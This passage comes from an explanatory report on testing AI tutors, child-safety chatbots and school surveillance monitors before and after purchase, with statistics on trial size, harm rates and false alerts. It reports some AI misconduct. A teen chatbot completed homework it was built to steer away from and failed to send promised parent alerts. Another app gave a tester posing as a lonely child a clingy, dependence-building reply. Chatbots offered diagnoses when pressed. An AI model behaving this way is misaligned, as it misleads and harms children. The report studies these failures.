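- P is the share of schools that get the tutor.
- J is the total number of schools.

Suppose ρ is 0.15, R² is 0.6, 100 pupils in each school take the test, and half of the schools get the tutor. Differences between schools contribute 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 to the numerator. Differences between pupils contribute 0.85 × 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.0034. With 50 schools, the denominator is 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = 12.5. Dividing 0.0634 by 12.5, taking the square root and multiplying by 2.8 gives about 0.20 SD.

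A trial of 50 schools with 100 pupils each could detect effects as small as 0.199 SD, which would be enough to test an excellent tutor. To detect 0.06 SD, roughly the yearly gain in Tennessee, the trial would need about 550 schools. Testing more pupils in each school barely helps, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between schools. With 200 pupils per school, the smallest effect the 50-school trial could detect would only fall to 0.197 SD.

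Large education trials are often too imprecise to show whether a programme works. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation and a federal research centre in the United States. The average effect was 0.06 SD, and the average 95% confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide. A trial with those results would be compatible with effects ranging from a loss of 0.09 SD to a gain of 0.21 SD, so it would give little support to a vendor who called the product promising or a critic who called it a failure.

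With only 53 clusters, Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee trial could detect an effect of about 0.05 SD a term. By the formula, a trial that assigned 53 whole schools, with as few pupils in each as Tennessee had in each grade, would reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 SD or more. The Tennessee trial compared grades within the same school, which removed most of the differences between schools. Adjusting for pupils' scores at the start of each term then cut the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, from 0.046 to 0.019 SD, about the same improvement as having six times as many clusters. The trial also combined results from five terms. Its estimate for a full school year was less precise, with a standard error of 0.035 SD, so the estimated gain of 0.062 SD a year remains somewhat uncertain.

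Assigning pupils individually can save even more. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science revision in which an online platform assigned each pupil by chance, and pupils in the comparison group couldn't open the tutor's lessons on that topic. With the same R² of 0.6 and equal groups in every school, the numbers needed fall sharply:

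| Smallest effect to detect | Assigning whole schools | Assigning individual pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 50 schools (5,000 pupils) | About 310 pupils |
| 0.10 SD | 200 schools (20,000 pupils) | About 1,250 pupils |
| 0.06 SD | 550 schools (55,000 pupils) | About 3,500 pupils |

Assigning pupils individually doesn't suit a product that changes the whole lesson, as Gemini did in Sierra Leone, and pupils may share what the tutor tells them. But it works well for testing the AI inside existing software, because the vendor can switch the AI off for some pupils and change nothing else. Any vendor with a few thousand users in schools that agree to take part could run such a test within a year.

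Testing whether the software beats ordinary teaching is harder, and most districts are too small to do it alone. A district that assigned ten whole schools could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.45 SD, which is more than intensive human tutoring usually achieves. It would learn more by joining a trial with other districts, or by assigning grade levels within its schools, as Hamilton County did.

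## Whether harm to children can be ruled out before purchase

Testing before purchase can show that some harms are rare, but no test can prove that a product will never hurt a child. A trial large enough to measure a small gain in maths can still miss a rare harm, and other harms may take a year or more of use to appear.

| Harm | Example | How to find it | Can a buyer find it before purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
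| Dangerous content | A chatbot helps a child to diet in secret | Test conversations | Often, if it is common enough |
| Wrong teaching | A tutor marks a correct answer wrong | Subject experts mark a sample of replies | Yes |
| Unequal treatment | A tutor makes more mistakes with one group | Compare results by group | Partly |
| Dependence and loss of independent thinking | A pupil stops trying problems alone | Follow pupils for a long time, with a comparison group | No, unless someone has already done the study |

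Wrong teaching is the easiest harm to measure, because a teacher can mark 500 of a tutor's replies in a few days. But the sample has to cover every subject children will ask about. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) asked 13 AI models questions typical of children aged 7 to 11 and found that factual errors were concentrated in answers about physical health, which a teacher who marked only answers about fractions would have missed.

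Unequal treatment may not be visible in any single reply. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which testers asked AI tools for teachers 100 times for a behavior plan for the same struggling, aggressive pupil, using typically white names in half of the requests. They found that the tools treated pupils differently by race. A teacher who asked for one plan would have had nothing to compare it with. Language can matter too, as answers scored lower when Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Urdu than when they asked them in English.

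Dependence is a change in the child, so a buyer can't detect it by questioning a chatbot for an afternoon. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports a national survey, but a survey can't show whether AI caused the habit. The Turkish trial could detect lost learning only because its comparison group sat the same exam without AI. A buyer can at least test whether the chatbot behaves in ways that might encourage dependence. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports that one app told a tester posing as a lonely 10-year-old, "I'd choose you every day".

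### Adults and software posing as children

People who work with children notice problems that a filter misses. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot replies to 19 practitioners, including social workers and therapists. In one example, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the chatbot suggested some. The reply contained nothing a filter would block, but it did not address a sign of abuse. The practitioners also thought that refusing to answer, which many safety tests count as a pass, could do harm, because a child who finally asks for help and gets none may not ask again.

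Expert review is slow, though. Reading 3,000 conversations at five minutes each would take one person 250 hours. Experts also disagree. One practitioner wanted more specific medical information in a reply, while another worried about chatbots being too specific, so a careful buyer would want at least two readers.

Testers can also use the product while posing as pupils. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test of OpenAI's teenage version of ChatGPT, which launched on 18 August 2026. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly on accounts registered to teenagers. Psychiatrists decided in advance which of the 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to help, and testers scored every reply against that list.

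ChatGPT consistently refused sexual roleplay, but other protections failed. When testers asked it to do their homework with its tutoring mode off, it usually suggested using that mode but still completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of them before the launch. Testers described crises for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media found that this delay applied to some of its accounts but not others. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s, partly because ChatGPT fell below a 95% threshold on three of the five most serious kinds of harm.

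The comparison before and after the launch is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The testers also didn't calculate how often their scorers agreed. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute that ran the test receives some of its funding from AI companies, including some whose products it evaluates, though the institute says it has full editorial control. Still, a head teacher who had read only the list of features would have expected the alerts to work.

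Renteria compares the institute's work to crash test dummies. Engineers checked those dummies against what happens to real human bodies, but simulated children have had much less checking. When Arif and colleagues had an AI model play the child, three people judged 100 of its messages and rated 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike at all.

### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test situations that researchers can run on many products. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on 106 scenarios that clinicians wrote about teenagers in difficulty. The researchers expanded these into 983 versions. For example, the teenager might accept a refusal in one version and keep pressing in another. An AI model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges with the chatbot being tested. A second AI model then gave the chatbot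 a pass, partial pass or fail on each of up to 22 safety criteria.

The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time with no special instructions and 24.9% of the time with instructions for talking safely to a teenager. Even with those instructions, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for the best chatbot to 43.6% for the worst, so a vendor's choice of model matters a great deal. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit, chatbots without the instructions became about 12 percentage points more likely to overstep by offering a mental health diagnosis. A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this increase.

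These percentages are higher than the failure rate for a single conversation, because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. The AI marker matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgments, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 judgments about how good a reply was, agreement was only 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

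Instructions can change test results so much that a school learns little about a finished product from tests of the underlying model. Arif and colleagues scored answers to 500 children's questions from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing indicated that a child was asking. When the instructions included the child's age, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. A vendor could quote these higher scores for a tutor whose instructions don't include pupils' ages.

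KORA, an AI child-safety project, tests finished apps through the screens children use. It held 1,144 conversations with 11 popular apps and graded 47% of the conversations as failing. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations. Education apps did better than companions and general assistants, which is mildly encouraging for schools. However, KORA held only four conversations per risk with each app. An app that failed half the time on a given risk would still have about a one-in-16 chance of passing all four.

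Benchmark results also go out of date. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than the earlier GPT-5.2, so a buyer can't assume that an upgrade is safe.

It also matters who checked a benchmark's prompts. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts covering ages 0 to 18. But *CAREBench* (2026), a rival benchmark, points out that no clinicians or child-safety specialists annotated those prompts.

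### Trials with real pupils

Pupils do things that testers don't think of. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) describes how ordinary curiosity or distress might get past filters that developers built to stop skilled adults. Of these methods, only a supervised trial, in which staff read the conversations and can step in, shows what pupils type.

Supervision also changes what pupils type. A girl who knows that her teacher will read the conversation may not mention what happens at home. Trials also require parental consent, and Cha and colleagues note that the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part in studies that require it. A supervised trial may therefore make a product look safer than it will be when a whole school uses it.

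### What auditors found behind the paperwork

Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute examined ten edtech platforms widely used in the UK. Its auditors read each vendor's documents, inspected the technology, walked through the system and compared the vendor's claims with what they saw. They recorded whether the vendor had demonstrated each safeguard fully, partly or not at all. A strong result in one area could not make up for a failure in another.

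The vendors generally had the right policies, but several couldn't show that they had tested their cybersecurity or put safeguarding controls in place. Rules for managing AI features were often thin or missing. Compliance documents were not a reliable guide to a platform's safety, because some platforms with impressive documents lacked working safeguards and some technically sound platforms were poorly governed.

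One unnamed platform for nurseries and primary schools used AI to summarise records of children's behaviour and development. Users could log in with a password alone, and the vendor's assessment of the risks to children's data was incomplete.

The EDDS Institute did not tell Parliament the vendors' names or how many of the ten had each fault. It also carries out the kind of audit it wants governments to introduce. Its scoring can be puzzling. It rated a maths platform "strong" on legal compliance but listed incomplete data protection records among the platform's risks. The audits are good evidence that a school shouldn't rely on documents, but weaker evidence about how often pupils are in danger. Only test conversations can show how a company's chatbot answers a frightened child, though an auditor can discover that the company has no working safeguarding process.

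### The rule of three

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a chatbot and none is harmful. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

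If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no harmful ones, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in 1,000. If pupils across a country have 5 million conversations a year, up to 5,000 of them could be harmful. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. In the Eedi trial, human tutors found nothing harmful in 3,617 AI drafts, so the upper bound by the same rule is about 1 in 1,200.

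If the testers find one harmful conversation in 3,000, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630. The vendor will probably fix that fault and say the other 2,999 conversations were clean. But the fix changed the product and was based on the test results, so the testers need a fresh set of conversations to claim the original upper bound.

The rule also assumes that the marker notices every harmful conversation. If an AI marker misses one in five, finding no harm in 3,000 conversations only shows that the rate of harmful ones is probably below 1 in 800.

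### When testers hold the wrong conversations

Even that bound holds only if the test conversations are independent and resemble a random sample of the conversations pupils will have, and tests rarely meet either condition.

If testers write 100 scripts and run each one 30 times, they get 3,000 conversations but test only 100 situations. Even if none of those conversations causes harm, up to 3% of the situations pupils will bring could still lead to harm. The Eedi drafts have a similar weakness because they came from chats with at most 165 pupils.

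A gap in the test scripts is worse. Suppose one real conversation in 100 is with a distressed pupil late at night, and the chatbot responds harmfully in one in 20 of those. Over 5 million conversations, there would be 2,500 harmful ones. If the testers never tried such a conversation, even 3 million tests without a harmful response wouldn't show how the chatbot handles one.

Unrepresentative tests can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. Benchmark designers choose hard situations, so a failure rate of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of homework chats will go wrong. To estimate from a benchmark how often a product will fail in use, a buyer needs to know how often each situation comes up. Herlin wants AI companies to share anonymised data on what children ask, and a school authority could require this in its contract.

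### From the first test to wide use

Because each method misses something, a buyer should use them in order and let more pupils in only as the evidence improves.

Testing should start before any pupil uses the product. Experts, adult testers and simulated children should try the exact version the school would get, with the same settings. This can expose common faults and put an upper bound on failures in the situations tested, but it can't show how pupils will use the product or how months of use will affect them. England's safety standards would be a reasonable starting list of things to test.

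A small supervised pilot comes next. If 200 pupils have two conversations a week for ten weeks, staff will have 4,000 conversations to read, which takes about 200 hours at three minutes each. The pilot shows what pupils really ask, so testers can fill the gaps in their scripts. But even if no pupil in the pilot comes to harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three (3 ÷ 200). A pilot held only in lessons also doesn't test use at night. Utah has a version of this stage, a supervised, time-limited trial in real classrooms that a tool must go through before statewide use (Mote, 2026, *Written testimony* to the US Senate).

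If the pilot goes well, more schools can join under stopping rules that set in advance what result will pause the product and who can order the pause. A single serious injury that may be linked to the product should be enough to pause it while somebody investigates. For common, minor faults, the decision should depend on how many there are. Suppose a district will accept a factual error in one conversation in 100, and checks 2,000 randomly chosen conversations each month. It could pause the product at 30 errors. A product exactly at the limit would average about 20 errors a month and reach 30 by chance about 2% of the time, while one with twice the acceptable error rate would reach 30 about 95% of the time.

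The district needs to agree these numbers before it has spent money and effort it won't want to waste. It should also test the off switch. A randomised rollout can reveal slower harms, such as pupils giving up sooner when they work alone, as long as some schools wait at least a year to join.

Once a product is in wide use, buyers need to pool their reports of harm. Suppose a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation in 100,000. A district with 50,000 conversations a year has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one case, and if it did, it would probably treat it as an isolated case. A hundred such districts would together see about 50 cases a year, and anyone comparing their reports could spot the pattern. Each report should give the product, the version, the pupil's age group and what happened, without identifying the child.

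Shared reports are good at revealing new kinds of harm, but they don't reliably show how common each kind is because staff don't notice or report every case. They will also miss dependence, which rarely produces an incident to report. Contracts would have to stop vendors from keeping incidents confidential, and somebody would have to run the register. Mote has proposed a national laboratory for child AI safety in American schools, which might be suitable for this.

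### How much harm to tolerate

No product is free of risk, so a buyer needs to set a limit on acceptable risk as the basis for a stopping rule. Common Sense Media rates each harm by its severity and likelihood. A negligible harm never rates worse than "low" risk, even if testers expect it to happen. A severe harm rates "high" if it is unlikely and "unacceptable" if it is any more likely than that. The approach is sensible, but people interpret words like "unlikely" differently, so a contract needs to state likelihoods as numbers.

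One way to get them is to ask how many cases a year would be tolerable across all the pupils involved, then divide by the number of conversations. For 5 million conversations, an authority might choose limits like these:

| Harm | Tolerable cases a year | Tolerable rate | Clean conversations needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual mistake that later teaching can correct | 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
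| Upsetting content, with no lasting injury | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Advice that could lead to serious injury | 5 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

The figures are illustrations, and people will disagree about them, especially the last. They should also depend on the benefit. A tutor that hasn't been shown to teach anything doesn't justify even a small risk of serious injury. The number of users matters too, since a rate that produces one case a year in a small district could produce hundreds across a country.

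Nobody is likely to read 3 million ordinary conversations before a purchase, but testers can concentrate on the dangerous ones. If one real conversation in 1,000 involves a risk of serious injury, the chatbot can fail in one in 1,000 of those and stay within the limit of 1 in 1 million. Showing that its failure rate is this low takes 3,000 tests of dangerous situations without a failure, which is feasible. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of how often such situations arise, and the pilot is too small to estimate that precisely.

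A buyer can also choose a product that cannot cause a particular harm. A reading tutor that uses only sentences from a fixed library can't generate new sentences containing dangerous advice, and staff can read the whole library before signing the contract. They would still need to test whether the tutor marks children down for their accents.

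## What a monitoring system must show

An AI monitor can lead to harm even when it interprets a child's words correctly, because the adults who get the alert decide what happens next. A company that sells one is in effect claiming that its alerts are accurate, that staff act on them well, and that fewer children come to harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, software could find every suicidal message in a district without saving anyone if no counsellor is free to see the children who wrote them.

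### From scan to phone call

Gaggle's software covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 American districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how it works. The software scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. If it finds a possible sign of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at Gaggle. If the reviewer thinks it could be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. When danger seems imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and in rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the child.

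Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) gives the numbers at each stage for the 2024–25 school year:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Items scanned | 6.9 billion |
| Items a person reviewed | 8.7 million |
| Incidents reported to districts | 482,203 |
| Incidents that led to an emergency phone call | 26,855 |

Reviewers forwarded roughly one item in 18, so a district that tested only the algorithm would learn little about the alerts it will get. The reviewers are part of the product, and changing their training or workload could affect it as much as new software would.

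GoGuardian's Beacon, a rival product, scans pupils' searches for signs of self-harm and violence and, since summer 2025, has also scanned their conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Districts often rely on local police to follow up its alerts after hours. LA School Report found in 2022 that GoGuardian's alerts in Baltimore went to school police automatically, including on nights and weekends. Almost half of American schoolchildren are under this kind of surveillance, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024).

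### Why most alerts can be wrong

Take 10,000 pupils, of whom 100 are at real risk. A monitor that catches 80% of them produces 80 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 495 false ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged pupils are at risk, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real case, is 14%. The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = *sr* / [*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

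Here *s* is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, *r* is the share of pupils at risk, and *f* is the share of other pupils it wrongly flags. If the monitor always catches 80% of real cases, the results look like this:

| Pupils at risk | Wrong flags | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
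| 10 | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

If 10 of 10,000 pupils are at risk, a monitor that wrongly flags just 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alerts. Even if it also flags all 10 pupils at risk, more than nine in ten of its alerts will be false.

The last row shows how much depends on what counts as a real case. *Introduction to a Special Series on Youth Suicide* (Ayer and Dickstein, 2025) reports that in annual surveys, about 20% of American high school students say they have seriously considered suicide, 10% that they have attempted it and 2.5% that they sought medical attention for an attempt. If two vendors used the same software, one that counted everyone in the 20% as a real case could report a far higher positive predictive value than one that counted only pupils in immediate danger. A contract therefore has to define a real case before anyone measures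 accuracy.

The monitor in the first example also misses 20 pupils at risk, some of whom may never have typed anything it could detect. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. If only half of the pupils at risk write about it on a school account, a monitor that catches 80% of what they write will find only 40% of all pupils at risk.

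Tests on public data can't show how accurate a monitoring system will be in a school. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test on 250 Reddit posts, in which AI screening caught 90% of the posts from a forum for suicidal people. It also flagged about 23% of the posts labelled safe. Many of these came from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, so some of the "false" alarms were probably reasonable. Homework should set off far fewer false alarms, but pupils in danger may write much less openly than people posting on a suicide forum.

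### The record in Lawrence and Vancouver

Vendors rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from reporters. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One former pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

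Officials found something worth their attention in just over a third of the alerts. That would be a good positive predictive value for a rare danger, but it doesn't mean that a third of the flagged pupils were in danger. The officials also worked for the district that had bought the software, and knew that it had flagged each case. They say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alarms.

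In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At one arts school, it flagged about one in four. If 1% of Vancouver's pupils were at serious risk of suicide, then at most one flagged pupil in ten would be at that risk, even if the monitor found them all. Gaggle also looks for bullying and violence, so the alerts for the other nine would not all be mistakes. Bryan and Lurye saw many serious cases in the screenshots, along with false alarms such as an essay about the importance of consent.

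They saw these because the district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents that had no password protection. At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about their gender identity, in documents that staff could now read. Gaggle has since limited access to the screenshots after 72 hours. Better accuracy would not have prevented this harm, because none of it depended on a false alert.

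### What adults do with an alert

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers interrogated her, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

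The software had done its job by finding a sentence about killing people. The adults who read it either missed the context or felt unable to act on it, because Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". That is a fair defence of the software, but Gaggle sells it in states with such laws, and schools there should expect that some students' jokes will be reported to the police and followed up.

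Police can also become involved when a pupil is thought to be suicidal. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 cases ended in involuntary hospitalisation for a mental health examination. Some of those children may have needed it urgently, but nobody has published what happened to them afterwards, so the figure doesn't show how often hospitalisation helped or how often it caused avoidable trauma. *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes an Arizona lawsuit over a school's punishment of a pupil for an email draft written off campus.

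Monitoring may also get some groups of students into trouble more often than others. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns on digital rights. In the survey, 55% of LGBTQ+ students said that they or someone they knew had got into trouble over flagged activity, compared with 41% of other students. Because several students can know the same person, these figures don't show how often students get into trouble, but they are a good reason to measure it.

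The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, advised schools not to buy a monitor until they have enough mental health staff, a plan for helping the pupils they identify, and rules for handling alerts. An authority can check all of this without the vendor's data. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 study of these systems for the research organisation RAND, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver was paying $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of employing one extra counsellor.

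### Children whom alerts have reached

Some alerts have clearly reached children in time. Tracy Clements, a school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, had little interest in Beacon when her district first tried it. Within weeks it alerted her that a student had searched for how much of a medicine it takes to kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house and found pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes a New York Times account of a girl called Madi, who texted a friend at night that she planned to overdose. The school's head counsellor passed the alert to the police, and by the time they reached Madi she had taken about 15 pills.

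Administrators also argue that monitoring finds children whom nobody was worried about. Clements told The Beacon, in an article republished by The Pitch, that pupils with good social skills can hide their distress from adults but "are more honest with Google". One middle school pupil near Seattle, who may have been trafficked, wrote messages on a school account knowing that a staff member would read them. Gaggle (2021) told US senators about a pupil who wrote that another had hidden a knife in a bus seat and planned to use it. K-12 Dive reported that RAND's interviews with school staff and health workers also found real cases.

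Schools don't need a randomised trial to believe that Madi needed help that night. These cases show that a monitor can save a life, but not how often it does, how many of the children a friend or parent would have reached anyway, or how much the false alarms harm everyone else. RAND researchers writing in Time pointed out that nobody had documented how many children the programs missed, how schools and police responded, or what happened to the pupils. The 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

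### Counting lives saved

Gaggle says it helped to save 1,088 pupils' lives in 2024–25. In *Suicide & Self-Harm*, a post on the company's website, Railton (2021) explains that Gaggle counts a life as saved if the district says so or if the pupil wrote a clear and definite plan. Either is a good reason to act. But many children who make a plan don't carry it out, and some who would have tried would have survived or got help from someone else.

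A rough check suggests that Gaggle's count of 1,088 lives saved is much too high. Suicide kills about four in every 100,000 American children of school age each year, which would mean about 240 deaths among Gaggle's 6 million pupils. If Gaggle had prevented 1,088 more, its pupils would have been dying at more than five times the national rate without it. American children never died by suicide at close to that rate before schools had monitors. The number of lives saved could still be well above zero, but it is probably a small fraction of 1,088.

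Without a comparison, a rising count of lives saved is weak evidence that a monitoring system works. Rountree (2026), a Gaggle lobbyist, told Montana legislators that the company had saved 5 lives there in 2022–23, 8 the next year and 17 the year after. The count may have risen because more children were in danger, more schools joined, or reviewers judged more messages to contain a plan.

GoGuardian (2025) claims that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to its footnote, Beacon alerted schools to 18,623 students at risk. The claim follows from that count only if every alert was right, every child would otherwise have come to harm, and every school's response worked.

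GoGuardian has better evidence in *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compares 65 counties that used Beacon steadily with 1,236 control counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for region and demographics. Buyers should take this study more seriously than a count of alerts because it is an attempt to estimate what would have happened without the product.

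The study still doesn't show that Beacon caused the difference. Districts worried enough to buy a monitor may also hire counsellors or train teachers. Neosho had about two student suicides a year before Beacon and none in the four years after, but it had also set up a community task force and taught pupils coping skills, and Clements doesn't give the software full credit. The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. If Beacon covered half of the young people in a county, the suicide rate in that half would have had to fall by about 53% to lower the county's by 26.4%. According to the study, "causal inferences are limited", but GoGuardian's announcement cites it as part of a "proven track record of helping save lives".

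A recent study of 988, the American suicide crisis line, shows what an estimate of lives saved needs. Researchers in Boston used deaths from 1999 to June 2022 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide after the line opened in July 2022. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, they expected 39,901 deaths by the end of 2024 and observed 35,529, or 11% fewer. Something other than the crisis line may have helped, but the drop was larger, at 18.2%, in the ten states where answered calls rose most, as one would expect if the line was working. Gaggle knows when each of its districts started, so outside researchers could make a similar comparison if it gave them the dates.

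### Cameras that look for guns

Weapon detectors have the same problem with rare events, and a false alarm can bring armed police. Omnilert's software looks for visible guns in footage from a school's existing cameras. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school, which decides whether to call the police. Baltimore County connected the system to more than 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced one false alarm every ten years, the county would get about 700 a year, or roughly four every school day.

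On 20 October 2025 the system issued a gun alert for a teenager who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. School officials looked at the footage, recognised the crisp packet and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the police still came, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. Four students have sued the county, school officials, police officers and Omnilert, alleging that officers arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel and handcuffed them. Maryland's education inspector found a failure in how the school delegated authority, and found that the principal had apparently never had training on the system.

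Detectors also miss guns. A survivor of a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville is suing Omnilert because its system, which cost more than $1 million, did not detect the attacker's pistol, according to PCWPlus' *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen*. The survivor alleges that the company knew or should have known that the system was limited by factors such as camera angle, lighting and distance to the gun. Carder's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (2026) reports that a detection system in another district found six real firearms. A Pennsylvania high school that was helping to train a different detector switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday objects for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

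In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising in the United States, accused Evolv Technologies of deceiving customers by claiming that its AI entrance scanners could find weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The commission alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a knife later used in a stabbing, and had stopped pupils over things like laptops and water bottles. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims without evidence and let some schools cancel their contracts.

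A buyer can check a weapon detector more easily than a suicide monitor. When the building is empty and the police know about the test, staff can carry replica guns past the cameras 200 times, in different light and at different distances, and count the misses. They can then run the system for a month of ordinary school days, with alerts going only to a trained reviewer, and count the false alarms.

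### An evaluation a district could run

A district can use a blind review to measure the accuracy of monitors that read pupils' writing. It could mix 400 flagged messages with 400 unflagged ones, remove the names, and ask two clinicians to judge each message without knowing which were flagged. The clinicians would need the agreed definition of a real case and enough of the surrounding conversation to recognise a joke. If they judged 140 of the 400 flagged messages to be real cases, the positive predictive value would be 35%, give or take about 5 points. Someone would also need to be able to identify a child quickly if a reviewer found an urgent case that the school had missed.

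Missed cases are harder to find. In the hypothetical district, the monitor failed to flag 20 at-risk pupils. They are among more than 9,400 unflagged pupils, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. A better method is to start with at-risk pupils the school learned about in another way, such as through a friend, a parent, a counsellor or a hospital. If there were 50 such pupils last year and the monitor had already flagged 30 of them, its estimated detection rate is 60%. The true rate is probably lower, because pupils who confide in someone may also be more likely to write about their feelings. A confidential screening survey, with parents' consent and a counsellor ready to follow up, would find some of the at-risk pupils the school didn't know about.

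The district should break these results down by group. The Pitch cites research showing that algorithms are worse at recognising Black dialects, and that tools for detecting hate speech and bullying disproportionately flag posts from Black students. Testers could write the same 500 messages in two dialects and compare how often each version is flagged. They could also compare harmless messages that mention being gay with ones that don't, which avoids asking any pupil about their sexuality.

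Whether staff read the alerts properly depends on their workload. If each of the 575 alerts in the first example took 40 minutes to read, discuss with the pupil and record, they would take about 380 hours, or ten weeks of a counsellor's time. Cutting wrong flags to 1% would reduce that to about three weeks. New Franklin, a Missouri district with about 400 pupils, has received hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 from the free version of a monitor called Bark. With that many alerts, staff could easily miss one about a real emergency.

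The district should also record what followed each alert: how long it took for an adult to speak to the pupil, whether anyone called the police, and whether the pupil got help or a punishment. Colorado's state tip line, which takes reports of concerns about pupils, already publishes similar figures every month, and a company that serves 6 million pupils could do the same. Safe2Tell's *February Report 2026* (2026) lists 3,008 reports to the tip line, 245 of them about suicide. Outcomes that month included 1,101 cases in which someone told the parents, 541 of counselling and 299 welfare checks.

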